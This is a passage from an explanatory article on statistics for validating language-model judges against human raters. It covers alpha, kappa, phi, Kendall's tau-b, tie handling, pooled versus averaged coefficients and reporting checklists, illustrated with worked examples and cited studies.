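These results don't give much reason to prefer AC2. For five of the six judges, alpha lies between the two versions of AC2, so AC2 is higher or lower than alpha depending on its weights. For GPT-4o, changing the weights moves AC2 by 0.15, more than the gap between alpha and either version. All three coefficients rank GPT-4o first and Mistral second, so the choice of coefficient wouldn't have changed which judge the company picked.

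Skew might matter more elsewhere in the project. When Pradhan and colleagues compared two legal research systems, the relevance scores were only mildly skewed (−0.49), while one measure of hallucination had a skewness of 5.13. Comparing coefficients on the hallucination scores would have tested their argument better. Even then, a higher AC2 value wouldn't show that AC2 was more accurate, because the dispute is about how much agreement to attribute to chance.

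### Error rates as the main result

Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the FNR and FPR first. These rates don't change with prevalence unless the responses also become easier or harder to judge. They also make it obvious when there is too little evidence. For example, if the judge misses one of four failures, its FNR is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 70%. A kappa of 0.20 is less informative because it could mean that the judge is bad, that failures are rare, or both.

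Error rates need a reference label, so they can't describe agreement among the human raters. For that, evaluators can report agreement on failures and passes separately, which shows where agreement is weak. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* traces the concern for separate figures to Cicchetti and Feinstein. Each figure is the share of one kind of label, counted across both raters, that the other rater matched. In the worked example, the judge and the majority match on 60 of 86 failure labels (70%) and 288 of 314 pass labels (92%). With the same error rates at 2% prevalence, agreement would be 23% on failures and 94% on passes.

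For a judge scored against a reference label, the error rates should therefore be the main result, with kappa or alpha as a supplement. Alpha remains useful for human raters, but readers need the prevalence to interpret it.

### When scores bunch together

The same problem affects scores on a scale. Suppose two raters give the same score to half of the items and differ by one point on the rest, so the average squared difference is 0.5. If their scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, pairing the scores at random would give an average squared difference of 4, so interval alpha is about 0.88. If the scores are all 4s and 5s in equal numbers, random pairing would give 0.5, so alpha is 0. The raters differ by the same amount in both cases, but in the second their scores don't distinguish between the items.

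*Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case. Four experts rated four analyses of interviews with psychiatric patients, one written by researchers and three by language models. They scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as credibility and coherence. Alpha was 0.84 for Gemini's analysis, 0.81 for Claude's and 0.69 for GPT's, but only 0.55 for the researchers', even though about 86% of the ratings were within one point of each other.

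Moskalewicz and colleagues explain the low value by the experts' scores for the human analysis, which were mostly 4s and 5s. That is a reasonable explanation, and the 0.55 doesn't mean that the experts disagreed sharply about the analysis. But the 86% isn't strong evidence of agreement either. No score for the human analysis was below 3, so two experts could be more than a point apart only if one gave a 3 and the other a 5. Even random scores in that range would often have been within a point. The experts agreed that the analysis was good, but we can learn little from their ratings about which of its qualities were better than others.

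Each alpha also comes from only 32 scores, four for each of the eight criteria. With so few scores, the difference between 0.55 and 0.69 could easily be due to chance, and comparing either with 0.667 gives a false impression of precision.

### Adding the judge to the human panel

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by checking whether alpha falls when the judge's ratings are added to the human raters'. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this for a judge that decided whether a chatbot had begun to answer a harmful request or shown willingness to do so. Alpha was 0.415 among the human raters and 0.378 with the judge included. They took the similarity as a sign that the judge was "a reasonable proxy" for people.

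The inference is weak because Krippendorff's formula also counts the pairs of labels that don't involve the judge. If *m* people label each response, the judge is in 2/(*m* + 1) of the pairs. With 20 people, that is less than a tenth, so even a terrible judge would barely lower alpha.

We can estimate how well the judge agreed with individual people from the two published alphas. The estimate assumes that every response had the same number of human labels and that the judge called responses harmful about as often as people did. The panel's alpha is then an average of the alpha among people and the judge's alpha with people, weighted by each one's share of the pairs.

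| People per response | Pairs that include the judge | Judge's implied alpha with individual people | Panel's alpha if the judge had guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 50% | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| **5** | 33% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| **10** | 18% | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| **20** | 10% | 0.03 | 0.38 |

If three people rated each response, a fall from 0.415 to 0.378 would mean that the judge agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with one another, but if 20 people did, the same fall would mean that the judge was hardly better than guessing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report 3,922 human ratings in total but, in describing this check, don't say how many each response received. The total isn't enough to interpret the fall, because only labels on the same response form pairs.

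Low agreement among people makes the test even easier to pass. Adding a judge that guesses lowers the panel's alpha by the human alpha times the share of rater pairs that include the judge. With three people per response, alpha would fall by about 0.21 from a human alpha of 0.415, but by about 0.33 from the worked example's 0.65. If the human alpha were 0, adding a guessing judge wouldn't lower the panel's alpha.

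Comparing the judge directly with the human labels avoids this dilution and needs no extra labelling. Ghandeharioun and colleagues could have computed alpha from only the pairs that included the judge, or scored its verdicts against the majority vote and reported its misses and false alarms.

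## Kendall's tau-b and agreement on order

A team that wants to know which of two chatbots is better only needs a judge that puts them in the same order as people do, even if its scores differ from theirs. Kendall's tau measures agreement on order by taking every pair of items and checking whether the judge and the human raters agree on which is better. Maurice Kendall introduced it in 1938. His paper *The Treatment of Ties in Ranking Problems* (1945) added the version now called tau-b, which allows for items with equal scores.

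### Counting pairs

A pair of items is concordant if the judge and the human raters score the same item higher, and discordant if they score different items higher. It is tied if either gives both items the same score.

Suppose people score four responses 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3. Four responses make six pairs.

| Pair | People's scores | Judge's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
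| **W and X** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | Tied by people only |
| **W and Y** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Concordant |
| **W and Z** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | Concordant |
| **X and Y** | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | Tied by the judge only |
| **X and Z** | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | Concordant |
| **Y and Z** | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Concordant |

With *C* for the number of concordant pairs and *D* for the number of discordant ones, the original statistic, tau-a, is

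tau-a = (*C* − *D*) / all pairs = (4 − 0)/6 = 0.67.

Tau-b has a smaller denominator. If *T*ₕ is the number of pairs that only people tied and *T*ⱼ the number that only the judge tied, then

tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*ₕ)(*C* + *D* + *T*ⱼ)) = 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.80.

The first bracket counts the pairs that the judge scored differently, and the second counts the pairs that people scored differently. Neither includes pairs that both the judge and people tied. The adjustment matters because tau-a can't reach 1 when there are ties. A judge that copied people's scores exactly would have a tau-a of 5/6, or 0.83, but a tau-b of 1.

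Both versions range from −1, for opposite orders, to 1. When there are no ties, the two are equal, and (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs that the judge and the human raters put in the same order. A tau of 0.67 then means that they agree on about 83% of pairs.

Tau-b still penalises a judge for using a coarser scale than people do. If people score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scores them 1, 1, 2 and 2, the judge never reverses the order of any pair, but tau-b is 0.82. Tau-b reaches 1 only if the judge ties exactly the pairs that people tie.

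### Ties on short scales

Short rating scales make ties common. Even if scores are spread evenly, about one pair in five will tie on a scale from 1 to 5, and one in three on a scale from 1 to 3. Real scores usually bunch together, which produces more ties. If 80% of the scores are split equally between 4 and 5, about a third of all pairs will tie. Researchers often use Kendall's tau on such scales. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) used it as the main measure for judges that scored summaries on a scale from 1 to 5 and answers based on retrieved documents on a scale from 1 to 3.

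A longer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to score responses from 0 to 100 and found that the models kept reusing a few numbers, so many responses still tied.

Researchers in machine translation have studied the problem because the yearly Workshop on Machine Translation tests automatic scoring programs, called metrics, against human ratings. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined the 2022 results. Experts gave equal scores to 53% of pairs of English–German translations of the same text, mostly because neither translation had any errors. A metric based on GPT-4 tied 70% of the pairs, while Metric-X, which gives decimal scores, tied fewer than 1%.

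Tau-b can hide large differences between such metrics, as an example from Deutsch and colleagues shows.

| | Scores for six translations | Pairs ordered or tied as people did | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| **Metric 1** | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 14 of 15 | 0.78 |
| **Metric 2** | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 of 15 | 0.77 |

Metric 1 gets one pair wrong, while Metric 2 gives different scores to four translations that people considered equal. Whether Metric 1 is better depends on its use. Metric 2 is better for someone who only wants to find the best translation, because the one pair that Metric 1 gets wrong is the top two.

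Ties can also make tau-b impossible to calculate, because the formula divides zero by zero if the judge gives every response the same score. This happens most often when evaluators calculate tau-b separately for each prompt and then average the results. Calculating it by prompt is useful because, when all responses are pooled, a judge can get a high tau-b by giving higher scores to responses to easy prompts, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt. But evaluators usually drop the prompts with no valid tau-b, so a judge can raise its average by giving the same score to every response on the hardest prompts.

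Deutsch and colleagues found that leaving out source texts without a valid tau-b had affected the 2022 results. The metric MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 source texts and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X averaged 0.296, which was higher than MaTESe. Anyone who averages tau-b over prompts should therefore report how many prompts were left out, and compare judges only on prompts where all of them have a valid result.

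As an alternative, Deutsch and colleagues proposed pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric orders or ties as people do. Metrics with decimal scores almost never produce ties, which would lower their accuracy, so the researchers added tie calibration, which treats any score difference below a threshold as a tie and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The best threshold depends on the data. For Chinese–English translations, the best threshold for the 2021 data worked poorly on the 2022 data, in which people tied 41% of pairs, compared with 23% in 2021.

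Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy when failures are rare. On the English–German data, a program that gave every translation the same score would be right on 53.4% of pairs, and the best metric reached only 60.5%. *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) lists results from the 2024 workshop, including those of a metric deliberately designed to ignore the translation it scores and use only a reference translation of the same text. That metric can't distinguish between rival translations, but its tie-calibrated accuracy was still 51.5%.

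Researchers haven't settled on a replacement. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later work that found tie calibration unreliable. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes correlating the differences between scores, which accounts for how far apart two translations are as well as which is better. The simplest course for an evaluator checking a judge is to report tau-b with the share of pairs that people tied and the share that the judge tied.

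### Order without level

Tau-b does not depend on how high or low the scores are. Suppose people score three responses 1, 2 and 3, and the judge scores them 3, 4 and 5. All three pairs are concordant, so tau-b is 1. But interval alpha is 0. The two scores for each response have a squared difference of 4, which is also the average squared difference between two of the six scores picked at random.

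The judge's high scores do no harm if they are used only to pick the best response, or to rank chatbots whose scores it inflates equally. The inflation matters if the scores have a fixed meaning. With a pass mark of 3, people would pass one of these responses and the judge would pass all three. The chatbot's average score would also be 4 from the judge, instead of 2 from people.

Tau-b doesn't measure chance-corrected agreement, although its expected value, like that of kappa or alpha, is 0 when the two sets of ratings are unrelated. Kappa and alpha reach 1 only when the labels match, but tau-b is 1 here even though the judge and people don't give any response the same score. Krippendorff's thresholds and Landis and Koch's verbal scale therefore don't apply to tau-b.

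Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) explain why they report several kinds of statistic together in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning. In the validation, GPT-5.4-mini gave each of 45 exam answers a mark out of 100. Three reviewers from a pool of five also marked each answer, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers then converted the marks to German law exam grades, which run from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark.

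| What the statistic measures | Statistic | Judge against the reviewers' average |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether higher marks go to the same answers** | Pearson correlation | 0.76 |
| **The typical size of an error** | Mean absolute error | 10.8 marks, or 2.7 grade points |
| **Agreement on who passes** | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 |
| **Overall strictness** | Mean difference | −0.01 marks |

If the judge had marked every answer 15 marks lower, the correlation would be the same, but the typical error would be larger and more answers would fail. The actual judge was neither strict nor lenient on average because its errors cancelled out, but they were still large for individual answers. An error of 2.7 grade points could easily fail a student who deserved a 5.

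The benchmark's main purpose is to rank 12 AI systems, so order matters more than level. The evidence on order is weaker for AI systems, which produced only 15 of the 45 answers. On those 15, the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.76 overall. Nagl and colleagues also ranked the systems with five other judges, and these rankings correlated with the first judge's at 0.92 to 0.97. The judges therefore agree with one another about the systems, but people marked too few answers from each system to show whether people would rank the systems the same way.

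The opposite problem, a judge that gets the level of scores roughly right but their order wrong, appears in a validation in *MAASAI* (Riggi, Ingallinera and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI assistant for astronomers. GPT-5.5 scored the assistant's answers to 94 questions about the research literature, from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria, such as scientific correctness. Astronomers scored 59 of the same answers.

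| Comparison | Range over the five criteria |
|---|---|
| **Judge and astronomer within one point** | 73% to 89% |
| **Weighted kappa, judge and astronomers** | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| **Spearman's rank correlation, judge and astronomers** | −0.14 to 0.20 |
| **Ordered alpha among astronomers** | −0.03 to 0.31 |

Spearman's correlation compares the items' positions in the two rankings, and Riggi and colleagues report that tau-b gave consistent results. The judge's average score was 3.56 and the astronomers' was 3.69, so the judge gave a fair idea of how highly the astronomers rated the answers overall. But its scores barely predicted which of two answers they would prefer.

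The astronomers hardly agreed with one another, and 31 of the 59 answers had only one human reviewer, so their scores may not contain a reliable order for any judge to match. The low tau-b may therefore reflect problems with the human scores rather than with the judge, which tau-b alone would not have shown.

### Ordering responses and ordering systems

A judge that is often wrong about single responses may still rank whole systems well, because random errors mostly cancel out when evaluators average hundreds of scores. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for one system's style.

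Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. They had five judges compare the same answers, then used the verdicts to rank the nine systems that wrote the answers.

| Judge | Kappa on single comparisons | Tau-b on the ranking of systems | System pairs in the voters' order |
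|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

The kappas are low for all five, partly because each comparison has only one user's vote, and that user may have unusual tastes. The researchers also left out comparisons that users called a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement, and the judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of cases. Even so, two judges with a kappa of 0.30 or less ranked nearly all the systems in the same order as the voters.

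The other three did much worse, so a team can't assume that averaging will fix a judge's mistakes. Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. They point out that the smaller models' better results show only that their preferences are closer to Arena voters' preferences, not that their verdicts are more correct.

Ranking nine systems is also a coarse test. Reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.056, and two unrelated rankings of nine systems have a tau between −0.5 and 0.5 about 95% of the time. GPT-6 Luna's ranking therefore cannot be distinguished from a random one, even though it is based on 4,000 comparisons.

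In a larger but older study, Gera and colleagues compared 48 judges on 63 systems that had each answered 500 prompts. The best judge's ranking had a tau of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's, so the two ordered about nine in ten pairs of systems the same way. Some small models trained to score responses did about as well as much larger general-purpose ones. How the researchers asked for a verdict, for example as a number or as a word such as "good", mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

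Judges that were more accurate on single responses weren't always better at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues explain that the number of errors matters less than how they are spread across systems. Most judges greatly overrated one model, Athene-70B, and often ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among judges. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to rank the systems less accurately (a correlation of −0.56).

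By contrast, judges that exaggerated the gaps between systems tended to rank the systems better (a correlation of 0.55). When people preferred one system's answers about 80% of the time, some judges preferred them over 90% of the time. This overstates the gap between the systems but leaves their order unchanged, and a wider gap is easier to detect with few responses.

A judge that treats all systems alike puts them in the right order when its verdicts are yes or no, as long as it does better than guessing. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that the order can be wrong with three or more score levels. Suppose a judge gives a 1 to every response that deserves a 2 and scores all others correctly. One chatbot's responses all deserve a 2. Another's deserve a 1 in 60% of cases and a 3 in the other 40%, an average of 1.8. The judge gives the first chatbot an average of 1.0 and the second 1.8, reversing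 their order even though it applied the same rule to both.

### How the choice of systems changes tau

A single tau for a set of systems can hide where the judge goes wrong. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) studied fourteen rankers, which are programs that sort search results by relevance. Seven used language models, and one was an ordinary keyword search. The other six, which the researchers call oracle rankers, sorted results using human relevance labels, one perfectly and five with deliberate mistakes.

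The researchers scored each ranker by how well it placed relevant passages in the top ten, first with human labels and then with labels from language-model judges. On a set of queries from 2019, the perfect oracle scored 0.892 and the best model-based ranker scored 0.747 with human labels. With labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oracle scored 0.864 and the model-based ranker scored 0.947.

The table gives results for three judges on two sets of queries. It leaves out a fourth, very small model whose labels were close to random.

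| Level | Statistic | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Single passages, four relevance levels** | Kappa | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| **Single passages, relevant or not** | Kappa | 0.27 to 0.46 |
| **All 14 rankers** | Tau | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| **The six oracles only** | Tau | 0.60 (2019 queries), 0.87 (2020 queries) |

The published scores show that a judge can have a tau near zero without ordering the rankers almost at random. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 2019 queries, the 91 pairs of rankers divide as follows.

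| Pairs of rankers | Number | In the same order as with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Two model-based rankers** | 21 | 19 |
| **Two oracles** | 15 | 12 |
| **Keyword search and any other ranker** | 13 | 13 |
| **A model-based ranker and an oracle** | 42 | 5 |
| **All pairs** | 91 | 49 |

The judge put every model-based ranker above every oracle, and these comparisons account for 37 of its 42 errors. It did well on every other kind of pair. Without the oracles, its tau would have been 0.86 instead of 0.08.

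Balog and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are strongly biased towards rankers built on language models. The size of the reversal makes some bias likely, but the test favours the oracles because their rankings were built from the same human labels used to score them. The oracles therefore benefited from any mistakes in those labels, and a model-based ranker would have lost points for correctly promoting a passage that people had mislabelled.

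Adding weak systems, by contrast, can make a judge look better. All three judges could tell that the keyword search was worst, which gave them 13 easy pairs. Teams usually face harder choices, such as whether a new version of a chatbot is slightly better than the old one. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested judges on pairs of systems with similar abilities and found very low correlations with human judgments. A tau calculated over a wide range of systems is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge can compare similar ones, and evaluators should validate the judge on systems about as close in quality as those they need to compare.

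When systems are very close, though, the human order may be due to chance, and tau penalises a judge as much for reversing a tiny difference as a large one. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced soft pairwise accuracy, which machine-translation researchers now often use. It compares how strongly the human scores and the metric's scores support the claim that one system is better than another, so a metric is penalised only slightly for narrowly misordering two systems that people could hardly separate. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), soft pairwise accuracy was the official measure for comparing systems at the 2024 translation workshop.

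## Which coefficients repeat one another

For pass/fail verdicts, tau-b, kappa and alpha are nearly the same statistic. In the worked example, kappa is 0.615, alpha is 0.616 and tau-b is 0.618. A paper that reports all three is therefore still offering only one piece of evidence.

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) worked out which coefficients duplicate one another and audited how 24 papers on language-model judges report agreement. Eleven deal mainly with graded scores, seven with choices between two answers and three with yes/no verdicts. Two combine several judges, and one covers several kinds of data.

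The audit lists no paper that reports several correlations for raw yes/no verdicts, so this duplication is a mistake to avoid but not a common one. The nearest case, CheckEval, asks judges yes/no questions but correlates the total scores. Papers rarely explained how they treated ties, invalid answers and "cannot assess" verdicts, which was a more common fault.

### Tau-b on a two-by-two table

Let *a* be the 30 failures that the judge caught, *b* the 10 it missed, *c* the 16 false alarms and *d* the 144 responses it rightly passed. With only two possible verdicts, a pair of responses is concordant only if the judge and the majority both fail one and both pass the other, so there are *ad* = 30 × 144 = 4,320 concordant pairs. A discordant pair consists of a miss and a false alarm, so there are *bc* = 10 × 16 = 160 discordant pairs. All other pairs are ties.

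Tau-b's denominator needs the number of pairs that each side separates. People separate every failure from every pass, which makes (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) = 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs. The judge separates every flagged response from every unflagged one, which makes (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*) = 46 × 154 = 7,084. Therefore

tau-b = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)) = 4,160/√(6,400 × 7,084) = 0.618.

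This is also the formula for phi, the correlation between two yes/no variables. Three other coefficients give the same number:

- **Pearson's correlation.** Write each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. The covariance is the share of responses that both sides failed minus the product of their failure rates: 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.104. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.400 and 0.421, gives 0.618. In letters, the covariance is (*ad* − *bc*)/*n*², and the *n*² cancels to leave the formula above.
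- **Spearman's correlation.** This is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. All the passes share one average rank and all the failures share another, so ranking only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. Shifting or stretching a scale doesn't affect Pearson's correlation.
- **The Matthews correlation coefficient.** Machine-learning papers often use this name, or MCC, for phi.

All five are undefined if the judge passes everything, because *a* + *c* is then 0. This can easily happen when a judge checks for a rare fault. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend printing the counts and marking the coefficient "not applicable", instead of dropping the criterion or entering a zero.

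### The gap between kappa and phi

*Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that kappa and phi are different averages of the same two numbers. In the worked example, these are the proportions by which the judge reduces misses and false alarms compared with randomly shuffling its verdicts. Shuffling would produce 30.8 misses and 36.8 false alarms on average. The judge makes 10 and 16, which are reductions of 67.5% and 56.5%. Phi is the geometric mean of 0.675 and 0.565, and kappa is their harmonic mean.

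The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is lower than their geometric mean unless the numbers are equal. Here they are equal only if the judge flags exactly as many responses as people fail, in which case kappa, phi and Youden's J all have the same value.

Rao and Callison-Burch therefore use the gap between kappa and phi to measure how much the judge's failure rate differs from the human raters' rate. The table compares the judge with the stricter version from the cost comparison, which has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 35%.

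| | Judge flags | People fail | Phi | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original judge** | 23% | 20% | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.616 |
| **More suspicious version** | 46% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The gap between kappa and phi is only a rough measure of how much the judge's flagging rate differs from people's. If people flagged 20% of the responses and the judge flagged 30%, kappa would be less than 4% below phi. The gap also doesn't show whether the judge flags more or fewer responses than people do. It is simpler to report the percentage that each flagged.

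When two raters use a label at different rates, the mismatch lowers kappa relative to phi, but not relative to raw agreement. For the invented raters whose disagreements all went one way, kappa was 0.31 instead of 0.20, and phi was 0.43.

Similar values of kappa and phi don't protect against an unlucky sample either. Rao and Callison-Burch show that when the judge's and people's failure rates match, both coefficients have the same sampling variance to a first approximation. In their example, the judge accepts 60% of items and people accept 50%, and the variances still differ by less than 1%.

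### Swapping the misses and the false alarms

Swapping *b* and *c* doesn't change phi, kappa, alpha, accuracy or F1. A judge with 16 misses and 10 false alarms would therefore get the same five values as one with 10 misses and 16 false alarms, if the other counts were the same.

| | 10 misses, 16 false alarms | 16 misses, 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Phi and tau-b** | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| **Kappa** | 0.615 | 0.615 |
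| **Alpha** | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| **Accuracy** | 87% | 87% |
| **FNR** | 25% | 35% |
| **FPR** | 10% | 6.5% |

The second column has 46 failures instead of 40 because the judge still catches 30 but misses 16. If both judges had been tested on the same 40 failures, the one with 16 misses would have had a phi of 0.57. Comparing their phi values on one validation set would therefore show that the judges differed, but not that the difference was in the misses.

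Once the number of responses is known, a two-by-two table has only three numbers that can vary freely, so the prevalence, the FNR and the FPR are enough to calculate every coefficient in the table above. The error rates can't be calculated from a single coefficient such as kappa, because many pairs of error rates produce a kappa of 0.615.

### Alpha and Fleiss' kappa

For several raters, papers often report Fleiss' kappa. Zapf and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi instead of Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi is a coefficient for two raters that, like alpha, bases expected agreement on the pooled labels. The only difference from alpha is the small-sample correction. If every item has the same number of labels, and *N* is the total number of labels, then according to Moss (2024), in *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*,

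alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa)/*N*.

The three people in the worked example gave 600 labels, so correcting for sample size changes their Fleiss' kappa of 0.6503 to an alpha of 0.6509. The correction matters only for very small sets, such as Krippendorff's example with ten items.

For panels of judges, Rao and Callison-Burch add a third coefficient that nearly repeats the other two, the average phi over all pairs of judges, and advise reporting only one of the three. But average phi matches the others only if the judges flag similar shares of the responses. For example, phi between the suspicious judge and the majority is 0.44, while Fleiss' kappa is 0.32.

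### Verdicts of "cannot assess"

Many judges can also answer "cannot assess" when a response doesn't contain enough information. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the consequences with 100 invented items.

| | People: pass | People: failure | People: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| **Judge: failure** | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| **Judge: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
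| **Total** | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

They compare excluding the "cannot assess" items, counting them as failures, and keeping them as a third category. The next table also includes counting them as passes, and adds the error rates.

| Treatment | Question it answers | Items | Agreement | Kappa | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exclude** | How good is the judge when both sides decide? | 70 | 71% | 0.42 | 33% | 25% |
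| **Count as a failure** | Do they agree on what to accept if doubtful items fail? | 100 | 70% | 0.39 | 27% | 33% |
| **Count as a pass** | Do they agree on what to reject if doubtful items pass? | 100 | 70% | 0.34 | 43% | 23% |
| **Keep** | Does the judge also recognise what can't be assessed? | 100 | 60% | 0.37 | | |

The same verdicts give an FNR anywhere from 27% to 43% under different treatments of undecided items. The right treatment depends on what happens to those items in practice. If a company blocks every response that its judge can't assess, it should count those responses as failures. However, a judge that abstains then scores the same as one that declares a failure.

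Excluding undecided items can inflate the score of a judge that abstains on everything difficult. The result describes the whole set only if abstentions are unrelated to item difficulty, so Rao and Callison-Burch want evaluators to report coverage, the share of items with a decision, next to any result that leaves items out. A kappa of 0.7 with 40% abstentions isn't comparable to the same kappa with 5% abstentions.

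The abstention rate also depends on the judge's instructions. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested increasingly forceful prompts and found that telling a judge to ignore presentation could make it more likely to abstain.

When few items are undecided, how they are classed makes little difference. Maiztegui and colleagues classed all six flags on which their models' vote was unclear as real failures, which gave a precision of 80.6%. Leaving those flags out would have given 80.3%.

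### Why three categories break the equalities

The proof for Spearman's correlation assumed only two values. If "cannot assess" counts as halfway between a failure and a pass in the table of 100 items, the three verdicts are equally spaced as scores, but their average ranks (18, 45.5 and 78) are not. As a result, Pearson's correlation is 0.367, Spearman's is 0.370 and tau-b is 0.346.

Placing "cannot assess" halfway between a failure and a pass is a choice that affects Pearson's correlation. Ranking it below a failure would raise the correlation to 0.40, and ranking it above a pass would lower it to 0.34. The multi-category Matthews coefficient doesn't depend on this choice because it ignores order. Here it equals kappa, at 0.370, only because the table is symmetric. Delgado and Tibau prove that the two coefficients always match in symmetric tables, though they can differ in others.

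Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that alpha and Fleiss' kappa can diverge when there is a third category. This happens when alpha treats the categories as ordered and Fleiss' kappa doesn't. If both use the same distances between categories, Moss's formula holds for any number of them.

On graded scores, different coefficients can therefore carry different information, but some still overlap. When Bedemariam and colleagues compared five models with people on a scale from 1 to 3, they reported four coefficients:

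| Coefficient | Range over the five models |
|---|---|
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| **Alpha, unordered** | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| **Alpha, ordered** | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| **Spearman's correlation** | 0.50 to 0.62 |

These amount to two findings. The models matched people's exact ratings only moderately well, and they did somewhat better when near misses or order counted. The overlap in the lower two rows is expected because *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that ordinal alpha for two raters equals Spearman's correlation when there are no ties.

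### Pooled and averaged coefficients

When a judge applies several criteria, evaluators can pool all the verdicts into one table, or calculate a coefficient for each criterion and average the coefficients. They can also combine the verdicts on each response into one overall verdict and measure agreement on that verdict. The results can differ widely. With ten criteria, a judge that is right on 95% of individual verdicts would get all ten right on only about 60% of responses if its errors were independent.

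He and colleagues validated their judge of code checkers on six sets of 100 items. Two sets asked whether a checker's warning was false, two whether the AI agent had worked well, and two whether the checker captured the security flaw. Kappa ranged from 0.760 to 0.861 and averaged 0.819. The pooled kappa, which they give as their main result, was 0.852, higher than four of the six individual kappas and equal to another.

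Pooling raised kappa because the share of "positive" labels differed so much between the sets. People gave that label to about 26% of the warnings but to 70% of the other items, so knowing only the type of question helps predict the label. A judge that called every warning genuine and accepted everything else would have a kappa of 0 in each of the six sets, but 0.41 after pooling.

The increase also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. "Positive" meant a fault in some of the six sets and an acceptance in others. If it had meant a fault in all six, the pooled kappa would have been 0.817 with the same verdicts.

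An average doesn't have this problem, but both an average and a pooled figure can hide a criterion on which the judge does badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested a panel of three language models on chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The panel's majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral".

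### What a report has to state

Rao and Callison-Burch end with an eleven-point checklist, and most of the points need only the counts that every validation produces. A short table covers the essentials for the worked example.

| What to state | Worked example |
|---|---|
| **The scale and the meaning of "positive"** | Pass or fail; a positive is a reported failure |
| **The full table of counts** | 30 failures caught, 10 missed, 16 false alarms, 144 correct passes |
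| **Undecided verdicts and their treatment** | None |
| **One coefficient, with its exact name** | Cohen's kappa, 0.615 |
| **The distances between categories** | Not needed for two categories |
| **The level of aggregation** | One verdict per response, with no pooling over criteria |

If a report includes several criteria or judges, readers need the counts for each one. The checklist doesn't cover the reliability of the human labels or the sampling, so the report should also give the agreement among the human raters, how evaluators chose the items, and any sampling weights.

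## Human disagreement and whether a judge can replace a rater

In the worked example, the judge's error rate was 39% (14 of 36) on responses where the three human raters disagreed and 7% (12 of 164) where they were unanimous.

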